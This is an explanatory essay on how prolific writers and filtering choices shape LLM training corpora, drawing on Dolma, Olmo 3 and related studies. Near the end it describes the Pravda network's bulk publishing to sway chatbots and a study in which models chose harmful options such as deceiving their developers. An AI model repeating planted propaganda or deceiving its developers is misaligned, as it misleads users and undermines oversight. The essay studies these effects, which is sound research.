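Political forums might attract hostile people, or they might make people hostile. In *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, Mamakos and Finkel (2023) tried to distinguish between these explanations by looking at how people who comment in partisan communities behave when they discuss other topics.

The researchers classified Reddit communities by how far their membership overlapped with left-wing or right-wing political communities. They counted the 467 most lopsided as partisan, including some with no obvious connection to politics, such as r/librarians and r/wrestling. Another 2,084 had a balanced membership and non-political subjects. They removed any comment from this second group that contained a word from a list of political terms, such as "democrat" or "amendment". They then used the Perspective API to calculate the average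 toxicity of 6.3 million users during their first year on the site.

About a million of these users had written at least five comments in partisan communities and five in non-partisan ones. People who were more toxic in partisan communities also tended to be more toxic in non-partisan ones, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation rose to 0.60 among people with at least 20 comments in each kind of community, whose averages were more reliable.

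The researchers also compared these users with 5.3 million who had never commented in a partisan community. In non-partisan communities, people who had commented on one side of politics were more toxic than this group by d = 0.26, and people who had commented on both sides by d = 0.54. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. These differences leave a lot of overlap. If toxicity followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the one-sided group would be more toxic than a randomly chosen non-partisan user 57% of the time, and a person from the two-sided group would be more toxic 65% of the time.

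Left-wing and right-wing commenters differed from non-partisan users by almost the same amount. People who commented on both sides were more toxic, which is evidence against the theory that users become hostile because they never meet their opponents. Some of these commenters may visit the other side's communities to argue.

Mamakos and Finkel followed individual users over time to test whether partisan communities teach hostility. If so, users' comments about films or programming should have become more toxic as they wrote more in partisan communities. But a user's partisan activity up to that point explained less than 0.1% of the variation in the toxicity of their non-partisan comments. The researchers concluded that hostile people choose to join political discussions.

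That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the toxicity of single comments varies so much. If the second half of everyone's comments were more toxic than the first by 6% of a standard deviation, the change would still explain less than 0.1% of the variation. The gap between the groups may itself be only about 10% of a standard deviation. In the average non-partisan community, comments from the one-sided group were 13% more toxic than those from non-partisan users, and the conversion to standard deviations uses the average and spread of the comments that participants in the 2024 experiment wrote elsewhere on Reddit. The test therefore makes a large teaching effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. People could also have learned hostile habits on other sites, or by reading partisan communities before commenting in them.

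The study suggests that people who argue about politics use a somewhat harsher tone in discussions of films and programming, even if those discussions contain no political opinions. It doesn't show that the most prolific political posters are the most hostile, because it sorted people by where they commented rather than how much, and five comments in a year were enough to count as partisan.

### What lurkers would have written

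*The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 preprint by Oswald, Schulz and three other social scientists, calls the difference between the few who write political content and the many who read it the "production–consumption gap". Iyer summarizes three main concerns from the paper, which draws on existing research: users may misjudge what the public thinks, researchers who study posts may make the same mistake, and their published findings may then mislead legislators and people who don't use social media. One proposed remedy is to display view counts alongside share counts. View counts would include people who read a post without responding, but wouldn't show whether they agreed with it.

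Reading more posts from the same people doesn't show what the silent members think. Suppose 40 of a forum's 100 members post, 30 in favour of a policy and ten against. Support across the whole forum could be anywhere from 30%, if all 60 silent members oppose the policy, to 90%, if they all favour it. More posts from the same 40 people would not narrow that range.

Pollsters often correct for missing people by giving extra weight to respondents of the same age, sex or education. This works if the missing people resemble the respondents who stand in for them. In the Reddit experiment, people's perceptions of the discussion predicted who stayed silent, but their demographics didn't. Giving more weight to posts by older women, for example, would not restore the views of people who stayed out because they found the discussion hostile.

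Researchers can learn about some unspoken opinions by asking for them privately. Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) reports on a poll by the think tank Populace and the polling company YouGov in which 61% of Americans admitted keeping their true opinions on sensitive topics to themselves. The poll also used list experiments, which let people reveal an opinion without stating it. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the average answers are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

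A list experiment can estimate how many people hold an opinion, but it doesn't produce the arguments, examples and qualifications they would have written. Getting those requires persuading them to write. Payment did this to some extent in the Reddit experiment, and comments in the paid communities were not noticeably shorter than those in the other communities. But people who write for money in a private group, with researchers watching, may not write what they would have posted in public.

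## Which prolific writers reach the training data

A post can influence a language model only if it gets into the training corpus. A developer has to be able to collect or buy it, and it then has to pass filters that remove most of what crawlers collect. Some of the remaining pages count more than others because developers train on them several times.

Most of the evidence comes from a few open corpora. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) note in *Dolma* that companies rarely describe the data behind commercial models. They fully documented how they built their own corpus, also called Dolma, which contains three trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI, which led that work, has since released several models, called Olmo, together with their data. Its December 2025 release is among the best documented recent examples. Dolma and the data in that release are both in English, so the hostile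 commenters on Naver, for example, contribute almost nothing to them.

### Leaving the platform

Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, so it misses nearly everything people post on much of social media, whether they post often or rarely.

For a long time, Reddit was the main exception. Anyone could read most of its communities without an account, according to *Exploring usability of Reddit in data science and knowledge processing* (2021). Developers didn't need to crawl the site, because they could download its whole history from an archive called Pushshift. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) reports 652 million submissions (the posts that start discussions) and 5.6 billion comments up to April 2019.

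Access narrowed in 2023, when X, Reddit and TikTok all changed the terms on which outside programs could collect posts (*Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026). Reddit then began to sell data it had previously given away, under contracts worth $203 million over two to three years, according to the prospectus for its 2024 stock-market listing. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements with Reddit that year. In mid-2024 Reddit also changed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not collect, to exclude crawlers without an agreement. Compliance is voluntary, but many developers comply. For example, the crawler that gathered academic papers for *Olmo 3* (2025) obeys such files and doesn't bypass paywalls.

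These changes probably widened the gap between open and commercial corpora. A company with a licence can obtain recent Reddit comments in bulk, including the short ones that open corpora throw away. Reddit's busiest users may therefore have more weight in commercial models than in any corpus outsiders can inspect. Meta and X don't need a licence for their own platforms, and both have said they train models on public posts. None of these companies publishes what share of its training text comes from social media.

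### What Dolma kept of Reddit

Filtering can greatly reduce a platform's contribution to a corpus. Dolma's Reddit portion contains 377 million documents, each a single submission or comment. Pushshift had already collected 6.25 billion submissions and comments by April 2019, and Dolma's data run to March 2023, so Dolma kept less than 6% of what people had posted.

Soldaini and colleagues dropped every Reddit comment shorter than 500 characters and every submission shorter than 400 from their corpus. The length rule alone excludes most quick replies. It would also exclude every comment in the study of toxic Reddit accounts by Kumar and colleagues, which covered only comments of 15 to 300 characters.

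The effect on a prolific poster depends on the length of their comments. Someone with 1,000 comments of 100 characters each loses all of them, but someone with 1,000 long comments can keep them all. A person with only five comments of 800 characters each can also keep all five.

Comments also needed a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of at least three, which Soldaini and colleagues required to avoid emotionally charged arguments and replies buried deep in a thread. Reddit users said they were more willing to upvote opinions they took to be the majority view in a community, so a minimum score is likely to favour each community's prevailing opinion. It may also increase the concentration of text among a few writers, as a similar filter did among Amazon's film reviewers.

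Other rules excluded deleted posts, posts taken down by moderators, and everything from 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that carried adult content. The developers then used a classifier to detect hateful and sexual text. They also removed exact duplicates, partly to get rid of "copypasta", text that users paste repeatedly as a joke. Removing duplicates gives less weight to people who post a lot by repeating themselves.

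The remaining text came to 89 billion tokens, or 2.9% of Dolma. If the most active 20% of commenters wrote 84% of it, the same share they wrote of all Reddit comments in a typical month of 2021, they supplied about 2.4% of the corpus.

Later developers have used very different amounts of Reddit. The breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) shows that, for OLMo 2, the institute took academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia from Dolma but left out Reddit. The small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) were trained on a mixture that was 11.9% Reddit. The amount of Reddit in the training data can therefore affect the weight of its prolific posters more than whether posting on the platform is very unequal or fairly equal.

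### Duplicates and repetition in Olmo 3

The main training corpus for Olmo 3 contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Most of the rest is mathematics and encyclopedias. Reddit is not a separate source, though the Common Crawl data may include some of its pages.

The developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots and discarded almost everything in them:

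| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Original snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages within pages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

Only about 1.2% of the documents reached the model. Many of the others were repeated captures of the same page, so this doesn't mean that 99% of writers were excluded. Removing copies mostly reduces the weight of widely reproduced text, such as a press release on hundreds of sites. It would also remove much of what people who mainly repost contribute. On Twitter, removing copies would affect about half of what the most active Americans post.

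The developers then put some repetition back. They sorted pages into 24 topics, gave each page a quality score, and included up to seven copies of the best pages in each topic. In their example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. A blogger with ten pages in the top 5% would then contribute 70 pages to the training data, while one with 60 pages that each appear once would contribute 60, and one with 100 pages in the bottom 40% would contribute none.

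Reddit users indirectly influence these scores. The classifier that assigns them was trained on examples of good text, some of which came from ELI5, a collection of answers from the Reddit community "Explain Like I'm Five", where people explain complicated subjects in simple words. The other examples were conversations between users and chatbots, or text in that style. A web page therefore scores higher if it resembles a clear answer to a question.

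Reddit also appears as a named source in midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining in which developers use more selective data. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote discussions from academic subreddits as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, or about 0.1% of the two stages together. The rewriting can preserve facts and perhaps some opinions from the original comments, but not their tone.

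Developers sometimes make up for a shortage of text by repeating what they have. *Mimir* (2026), which describes a small model trained partly on Danish, reports that eight small Danish datasets appear ten times each in every pass through the corpus. A larger one, with 2.08 billion tokens, appears four times, which makes it the second-largest dataset in the mixture. In a language with little text, this repetition can give a handful of authors many times the weight of their actual output.

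### What quality filters favour

Quality filters usually favour text that resembles what their developers already consider good, so they can unintentionally favour some social groups. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and applied it to American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Soldaini and colleagues cite this work when they call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

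*AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure how filters amplify or suppress writing by topic, region and occupation, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Organize the Web*. Some quality filters selected largely by subject matter, and programs meant to detect English missed English pages from some parts of the world.

Wettig and colleagues provide the most useful figures on social-media text. They classified a 200-billion-token sample of cleaned web pages by format and topic, then applied two widely used filters. The first, FineWeb-Edu, rates pages for educational value. The second, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles chatbot conversations and ELI5 answers. The Olmo 3 classifier is based on this second filter.

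| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
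| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

One filter cuts the share of text from comment sections and forums by about half, and the other raises it by about half. Both filters reduce the share of reviews, and FineWeb-Edu removes almost all of them, so the few people who write most of Amazon's reviews would have little influence on a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The figures are less certain for small categories than for large ones, because a program assigned the labels. Its labels matched those of a much larger model on about 92% of the pages that the larger model was confident about, but on only 80% in the worst category.

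The DCLM filter also raises the share of pages about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%, while FineWeb-Edu barely changes it. The increase matters because the evidence that prolific posters hold unusual views is strongest for people who post about politics. But the table doesn't show how much of the political text comes from forums and how much from newspapers or campaign groups. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists Reddit among the sites that the DCLM filter favours, but also Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange and Physics Forums, so much of the gain goes to people who answer technical questions.

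FineWeb-Edu, by contrast, contains a lot of writing about science and health. *CuraWeb* (2026) compared 50 million documents from each of several corpora and found that science made up 19% of the FineWeb-Edu documents and health nearly 18%. That leaves less room for arguments about politics or sport, whether or not their writers are prolific.

Filters for toxic language reduce hostile writers' share of the training data. A stricter threshold reduces it more but also leaves developers with less text. Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds on web pages. The strict one removed between 29% and 35% of the text and generally led to better results on standard tests. They chose the loose one, which removed between 5% and 8%, because the strict one would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens.

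Simple filtering rules can also remove informal writing. Dolma's developers borrowed one from C4, an older dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The rule deletes any paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, and it flagged 23% of the characters in their web text. Menus and headings must account for much of this, but the rule also removes posts by forum users who leave out full stops.

### Bloggers, companies and novelists

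Before quality filtering, personal blogs supplied almost three times as much of the web sample as comment sections and forums. Bloggers are also a self-selected minority, so the general concern about prolific writers applies to them, but we can learn little about bloggers' views from studies of heavy posters on Twitter or Reddit.

Organizations also write a great deal. Their product pages, news, descriptions of themselves, customer support and legal notices made up 18% of the sample, twice as much as comment sections, discussion forums and question-and-answer forums combined. The writers are mostly employees, who present the organization's position, which may not match their own opinions. Both filters in the table cut product pages sharply, which reduces organizations' share of the text.

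Wikipedia was the largest single site in the random sample of web text described in *Predictive Data Selection*. Others near the top included the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post, along with FanFiction.net and Literotica, two sites where amateurs publish stories. The most prolific contributors to these story sites might never appear in a study of social media.

Books give individual authors the most weight per work. The Project Gutenberg portion of Dolma has about 56,000 books and 6 billion tokens, or about 107,000 tokens per book. A Reddit document in the same corpus averages 236 tokens. A Reddit user would need about 450 comments that passed the length and popularity filters to match one book.

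Novelists were an especially important source of text for early models. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) recounts that OpenAI trained the first GPT only on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Google trained BERT on the same novels and English Wikipedia. About a third of the roughly 170,000 books that Meta used for its first LLaMA model were fiction. Fiction also complicates the link between how much a person writes and which values a model learns from them, because novelists write dialogue for villains as well as heroes.

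Wikipedia's most active editors have less direct weight than the site's reputation suggests. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.14% of Dolma and 0.04% of Olmo 3's main corpus as separate sources. Copies of their articles elsewhere on the web may add to this if deduplication doesn't remove them.

### Nobody seems to have counted the authors

Researchers have measured how much of a corpus comes from each website, dataset or document. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic web pages in which eight hosts (individual web addresses, such as a university's main site) supplied 33% of the tokens from web pages. Half of the text came from 37 hosts. One host supplied 9.3% of the tokens but fewer than 0.1% of the documents. In *Mimir*, ten of 161 datasets supplied two thirds of the tokens.

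Some documents are extremely long. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from the web, which averaged about 4,100 tokens each and totaled 32.6 billion. Two of them reached the counting program's limit of ten million tokens, so each contains at least as much text as 42,000 average Reddit documents from Dolma.

None of these measurements gives the share of text written by the most prolific authors, and no published audit of a large general corpus seems to include that figure. Each website's share of the text is a poor substitute because a personal blog usually has one author, a newspaper has hundreds, and a forum may have millions. A corpus spread evenly over a thousand sites could still draw most of its text from a few people on each, and a site that dominates a corpus could have more authors than all the other sites combined.

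Researchers could measure how concentrated authorship is in parts of a corpus. Reddit's records include usernames, so a researcher could match Dolma's Reddit documents to accounts and calculate the share written by the most active accounts before and after each filter. This would show whether the length and vote rules raise or lower that share. Bylines would allow a similar calculation for newspapers. Much of the rest of the web has no reliable author information, and, as with platform studies, the same person could appear under several names.

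### A Wikipedia that one person largely wrote

The Scots edition of Wikipedia shows how much of the text in a small language can come from one person. Scots is a close relative of English, spoken in Scotland and parts of Ulster. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of the edition's articles, roughly a third of the total. Many were English text with altered spellings and words picked from a dictionary. The teenager had started at 12 and meant to help.

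Language models had already learned from these pages. Google's multilingual BERT, released in 2018, was trained on about a hundred of the largest Wikipedias, including the Scots one. Nobody appears to have measured how much the invented Scots affected that model or any later one. The damage to the model's English would have been negligible because so little of the corpus was in Scots. But its training data had no other source of Scots to offset the errors.

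English-only corpora such as Olmo 3's leave this edition out, so the problem mainly affects multilingual models. Repeating scarce text, as *Mimir* did with Danish, would make the problem worse if such an author had written it, because each repetition would give the same mistakes more weight.

### Programs that write

Programs can now write far more than any person, but it is hard to establish how much of the web they have written. The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl through a detector and classified about half of those published from late 2024 onwards as mostly machine-written. The estimate relies on a single detector, and all detectors make mistakes. It also covers only recent articles, not forums, shops or the older pages that still fill most corpora.

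Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. The documentation for Olmo 3 labels about 57% of the midtraining data as synthetic. Two of the mathematics collections, which the language model Qwen3 produced by rewriting human pages, contain 7.35 billion tokens, more than all 56,000 Project Gutenberg books in Dolma combined. The text Qwen3 produced is mostly on subjects where opinions matter little.

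On social media, the people who use chatbots most to help them write may not be the prolific ones. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of machine assistance rose more among less active users. Their comments also became more ideologically polarized, while those of the most active users changed little in polarization and became less hostile. If chatbots lengthen occasional posters' comments, more of those comments could pass a rule like Dolma's 500-character minimum and make up a larger share of a corpus. But length is one of the signs the researchers used to detect assistance, and people can also write longer comments without help.

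Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit that opened in January 2026, is for AI agents only (programs that use a language model to act on their own). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The Gini coefficient for posts and comments together was 0.839, close to the average of 0.843 for the four ordinary human forums in the study of extremist communities. The power-law exponent was 1.70, close to the 1.75 estimated for editors of the Spanish Wikipedia. With an exponent that low, a larger sample should include an even more prolific account.

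A larger sample did include a very prolific account. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, gathered 1.54 million comments from 39,924 accounts. The median account had written one comment. The most active had written 120,969, or 7.9% of the total.

Posts alone were more evenly divided. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts over the site's first twelve days. This is consistent with Holtz's figure, which also includes comments, because most of the site's extremely active accounts became so by commenting.

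Sodano and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed activity may arise from basic mechanisms of interaction rather than anything specific to human behaviour. Moltbook is weak evidence for this, because people set up the agents and can decide how often they run. Price and colleagues note that the site did little to check whether accounts were run by programs or people. Some of the inequality in activity may therefore reflect differences between the people behind the accounts.

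Cleaning a corpus would remove much of Moltbook's text. According to Holtz, 34.1% of the messages were exact duplicates, and many others were cryptocurrency advertisements or phrases repeated in a loop. Even unfiltered, the 9.6 million words from those first days would fill only about 130 books of average length.

### Campaigns to influence models

Bulk text can get through the filters even when nobody is trying to influence a model. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found a polluted Chinese news site in mC4, the multilingual version of C4. The site's text repeats the same strings of words many times. Some of OpenAI's models associate these words with one another, so the researchers infer that similar pages were in the models' training data. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI has not released that data.

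Some organizations publish in bulk for political reasons, and observers suspect that they do so partly to influence what chatbots say. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims and published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

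Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. The four chatbots they tested repeated the network's claims in 5% of answers and cited its sites in 8%, mostly in response to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network was known to promote, which measures how chatbots handle those claims but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

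Neither study shows that the network changed what any model learned in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can cite an article that appeared after their training ended. To separate the effects of training from those of web search, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search turned off and compare models trained before and after the network expanded. Open corpora would allow a more direct check, because anyone can search them for the network's pages and count how many remained after filtering.

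## How the volume of text shapes what a model learns

Publishing millions of articles to influence chatbots can only work if the amount of text affects what a model learns. The same applies to prolific writers who have no such aim. Their influence also depends on whether their views differ from other people's and on how a model combines text from many authors when it predicts the next token.

### From people to posts

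Suppose each person on a site writes n posts and has a view v. The view can be a position on a scale, or simply 1 for people who hold some opinion and 0 for people who don't. A pollster would report the average per person, mean(v). Someone who picked posts at random would find the average per post, which counts each person's view once for every post:

average view per post = (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …) = mean(nv) / mean(n)

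The covariance of output and view, Cov(n, v), is mean(nv) − mean(n) × mean(v). It is positive if people with higher values of v tend to write more, and zero if output and view are unrelated. Substituting it into the formula gives

average view per post = average view per person + Cov(n, v) / mean(n)

Concentration alone therefore doesn't bias the average. In Pew's 2018 Twitter data, for example, Democrats and Democratic leaners made up almost the same share of the most prolific tenth of users as of everyone else, so counting by tweet instead of by person raises their share only from 60.1% to 60.8%.

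Unequal output does magnify any link that exists. If r is the correlation between output and view, the gap between the two averages is

gap = r × (standard deviation of n / mean of n) × standard deviation of v

On a site where the top 10% of users write 80% of the posts and output follows a lognormal curve, the standard deviation of output is about 9.4 times its mean. If the correlation between how much people post and how strongly they hold some value is only 0.05, the average for that value across posts will differ from the average across users by almost half a standard deviation. A correlation that survey researchers might dismiss as weak could therefore noticeably change a corpus.

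### How many voices there are in effect

Concentration also makes the average depend on fewer people. The effective number of voices is

(n₁ + n₂ + …)² / (n₁² + n₂² + …)

This figure equals the number of people when everyone writes equally, and 1 when one person writes everything. In the ten-person forum from the beginning, where members wrote 60, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 posts and four wrote none, it is 10,000 / 4,138, or about 2.4. If how much people write is unrelated to their views, the average view across the forum's posts varies by chance as much as the average view of 2.4 people picked at random.

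Large sites have more effective voices, but the number depends heavily on how much the most prolific accounts write. If the top 10% of a million posters write 80% of the posts, the effective number of voices is about 11,000 under the lognormal curve but typically a few hundred under the power law. If half of all posters hold an opinion, its share of posts would typically be within half a percentage point of 50% under the lognormal curve and about three points off under the power law. Even under the power law, this chance variation matters much less than a systematic link between how much people post and what they think.

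Chance matters more in small collections, where one person can write much of the text. If someone writes a fraction f of a collection, its effective number of voices is at most 1/f². A teenager wrote about a third of the Scots Wikipedia's articles. If those articles were of average length, its effective number of voices was at most about nine, however many other people contributed.

### Two worked examples

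Suppose 10% of users write 80% of the posts on a site. Of these prolific users, 40% hold a certain strong view, compared with 15% of everyone else. Within each group, people who hold the view write as much as people who don't.

If 10% of users write 80% of posts, and a view is held by 40% of those prolific users and 15% of everyone else, then 17.5% of users hold the view (0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 15%), but they write about 35% of posts (0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15%). The view is twice as common in the text as among the users, even though most prolific users don't hold it and the correlation between being prolific and holding the view is only about 0.2.

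The other example refines the earlier rough estimate for Naver, where the most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments. Kim and Noh report that the most active 1% exceeded the average output by 23 to 30 times that average, so they wrote 24% to 31% of the comments. If their share was roughly 27%, the next 9% wrote about 23%.

| Commenters | Share of people | Share of comments | Hateful comments |
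|---|---|---|---|
| Most active 1% | 1% | 27% | 15.2% |
| Next 9% | 9% | 23% | 11.6% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 50% | 5.8% |

As before, the last row applies the rate for the least active 40% to everyone outside the top 10%. Hateful comments then make up 6.4% if every person counts equally and 9.7% if every comment does. If the unmeasured half of commenters instead had a rate of 8.7%, midway between the rates for the least active 40% and the "next 9%", the figures would be 7.9% and about 10.8%, still about three points apart.

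On these figures, counting by volume raises the share of hateful comments by about half, while in the invented example it doubles the share of the strong view. Both calculations count posts rather than tokens, so the gap would be smaller for a language model if hateful comments are shorter than others.

### Predicting a text by many authors

During training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that at some point in a discussion, 35% of the posts in the corpus continue with the strong view and 65% with something else. A model that gives the strong view a probability of 35% has an average penalty of 0.65. If it gives 17.5%, the share of people who hold the view, the average penalty is 0.74. Because training reduces the average penalty, it favours the share of posts over the share of people.

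That share depends on what came before. The best possible predictor behaves as if it first estimated who might have written the text so far, and then averaged what each of those authors would write next:

P(next token | prompt) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(next token | author, prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each author is

P(author | prompt) ∝ author's volume × P(prompt | author)

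The last term measures how well the prompt fits that author's writing. An author's starting weight depends on how much they wrote, and the prompt then raises or lowers it. If the prompt is about medieval tax law, an author who wrote millions of words about football has almost no weight, while someone who wrote one long essay on medieval tax law may have a lot.

In the first worked example, the starting odds for the strong view are 35 to 65 by volume and 17.5 to 82.5 by person. If a prompt is ten times as likely to come from people without the view, the odds become 35 to 650 by volume and 17.5 to 825 by person.

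| Prompt | Strong view, counting people equally | Strong view, counting by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Fits both kinds of writer equally | 17.5% | 35% |
| Ten times likelier from people without the view | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Ten times likelier from people with the view | 68% | 84% |

A prompt that fits the other writers cuts the gap from 17.5 percentage points to 3. Volume still multiplies the odds of the view by about 2.5 in every row, but when the view is already unlikely, this adds few answers. Four words that are each 1.8 times likelier from one group are enough to multiply the odds that the author belongs to that group by about ten, if each word is independent evidence. The number of posts should therefore matter most when a prompt contains little evidence about its author, as with a short question in neutral language.

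Real models only approximate this. They have limited capacity, and they probably distinguish kinds of text better than they distinguish individual people. But models can retain rival answers side by side, as the account requires. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on false versions of facts, then asked it about each fact in ten ways. For 37% of the facts it had known beforehand, the model gave both the old and the new answer, depending on the question. It gave only the new answer for 29%, only the old one for 12%, and neither for the rest.

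### Adding partisan and hostile text

Researchers can test how much training text shapes the views a model expresses by changing that text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two existing models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), on six text collections of similar size. Three contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing news. The others came from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit communities. The researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, then tested the models on the 62 statements of the political compass test, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

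Training generally shifted the models' political scores toward the leaning of the text. RoBERTa moved furthest after training on left-wing Reddit text, from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most other shifts were small. With similar amounts of text, Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and news by 0.64, so the kind of text mattered.

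Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by using more partisan text and repeating it more often, but the scores stayed well short of the ends of the scale. We should expect this from a model that imitates the people who wrote its training text. A perfect imitation of left-wing Reddit users would score where those users do, and more text from the same people would not move it further. The small shifts are harder to explain. Feng and colleagues suggest that there was too little added text or training time to alter what the models had already learned. The test statements also look little like Reddit posts, so a model could have learned to write like partisans without answering a questionnaire as they would.

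Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a billion-parameter model from scratch several times. Each time, they used the same amount of cleaned web text but added a different amount of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, ranging from 0% to 25% of the corpus. They then prompted each model with statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset and scored the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 100.

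| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak adjustment of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

When 4chan text made up a tenth of the training corpus, the model's toxicity before any treatment to reduce it rose by 8 points on one set of prompts and 15 points on another. After every treatment in the table, however, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Li and colleagues found that the 4chan text gave models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress.

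In the mixture, the extra 4chan text raised the starting odds of a hostile author but also made hostile authors easier to tell apart from others, so an instruction to be respectful could shift the odds further. However, above 10% 4chan text, toxicity after adjustment began to rise again, and the strongest adjustments made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. These results are about tone. It is less clear that a model could as easily set aside a political assumption that many polite authors share.

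### Why a small share can have a large effect

In the newest of these experiments, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the training text about artificial intelligence. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In some corpora, about 1% of the text was added machine-written documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either well or badly. The researchers asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each offering one acceptable option and one harmful one, such as deceiving its developers.

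The model without added documents chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved systems raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. On a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate was 40% both without added documents and with those about badly behaved systems, but 6% with those about well-behaved ones.

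Adding the same share of text, 1% of the corpus, thus had a small effect in one direction and a very large effect in the other. Filtering had an intermediate effect, although it changed much more of the data. The researchers flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as being about AI or hostile machines and replaced it with other text, which lowered harmful choices on the main questions from 45% to 31%.

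The mixture formula suggests a reason, which is that a writer's influence depends on their share of the text that fits the prompt. That share may be much larger than their share of the whole corpus. If 0.5% of a corpus fits questions about how an AI assistant should behave, adding another 1% that fits equally well would make two thirds of the relevant text new. Tice and colleagues wrote close to 3,000 documents for each main question, so their additions fitted unusually well. The bad examples may have had less effect because the web already contains many stories about dangerous machines.

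By the same reasoning, someone who writes constantly about an obscure subject could influence a model's answers about it more than a far more prolific poster influences its answers about national politics, which millions of others also write about.

Some of the effect survived post-training. When the models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained without added documents. The model trained on the bad examples also behaved better than the one without added documents, as happened with 4chan text. So the direction of an effect before post-training doesn't always predict its direction afterwards.

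Other researchers have compared existing models with their training data instead of training new models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from the training data of three open model families. In the pretraining corpora, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between positions in the data and in the models' answers was 0.88.

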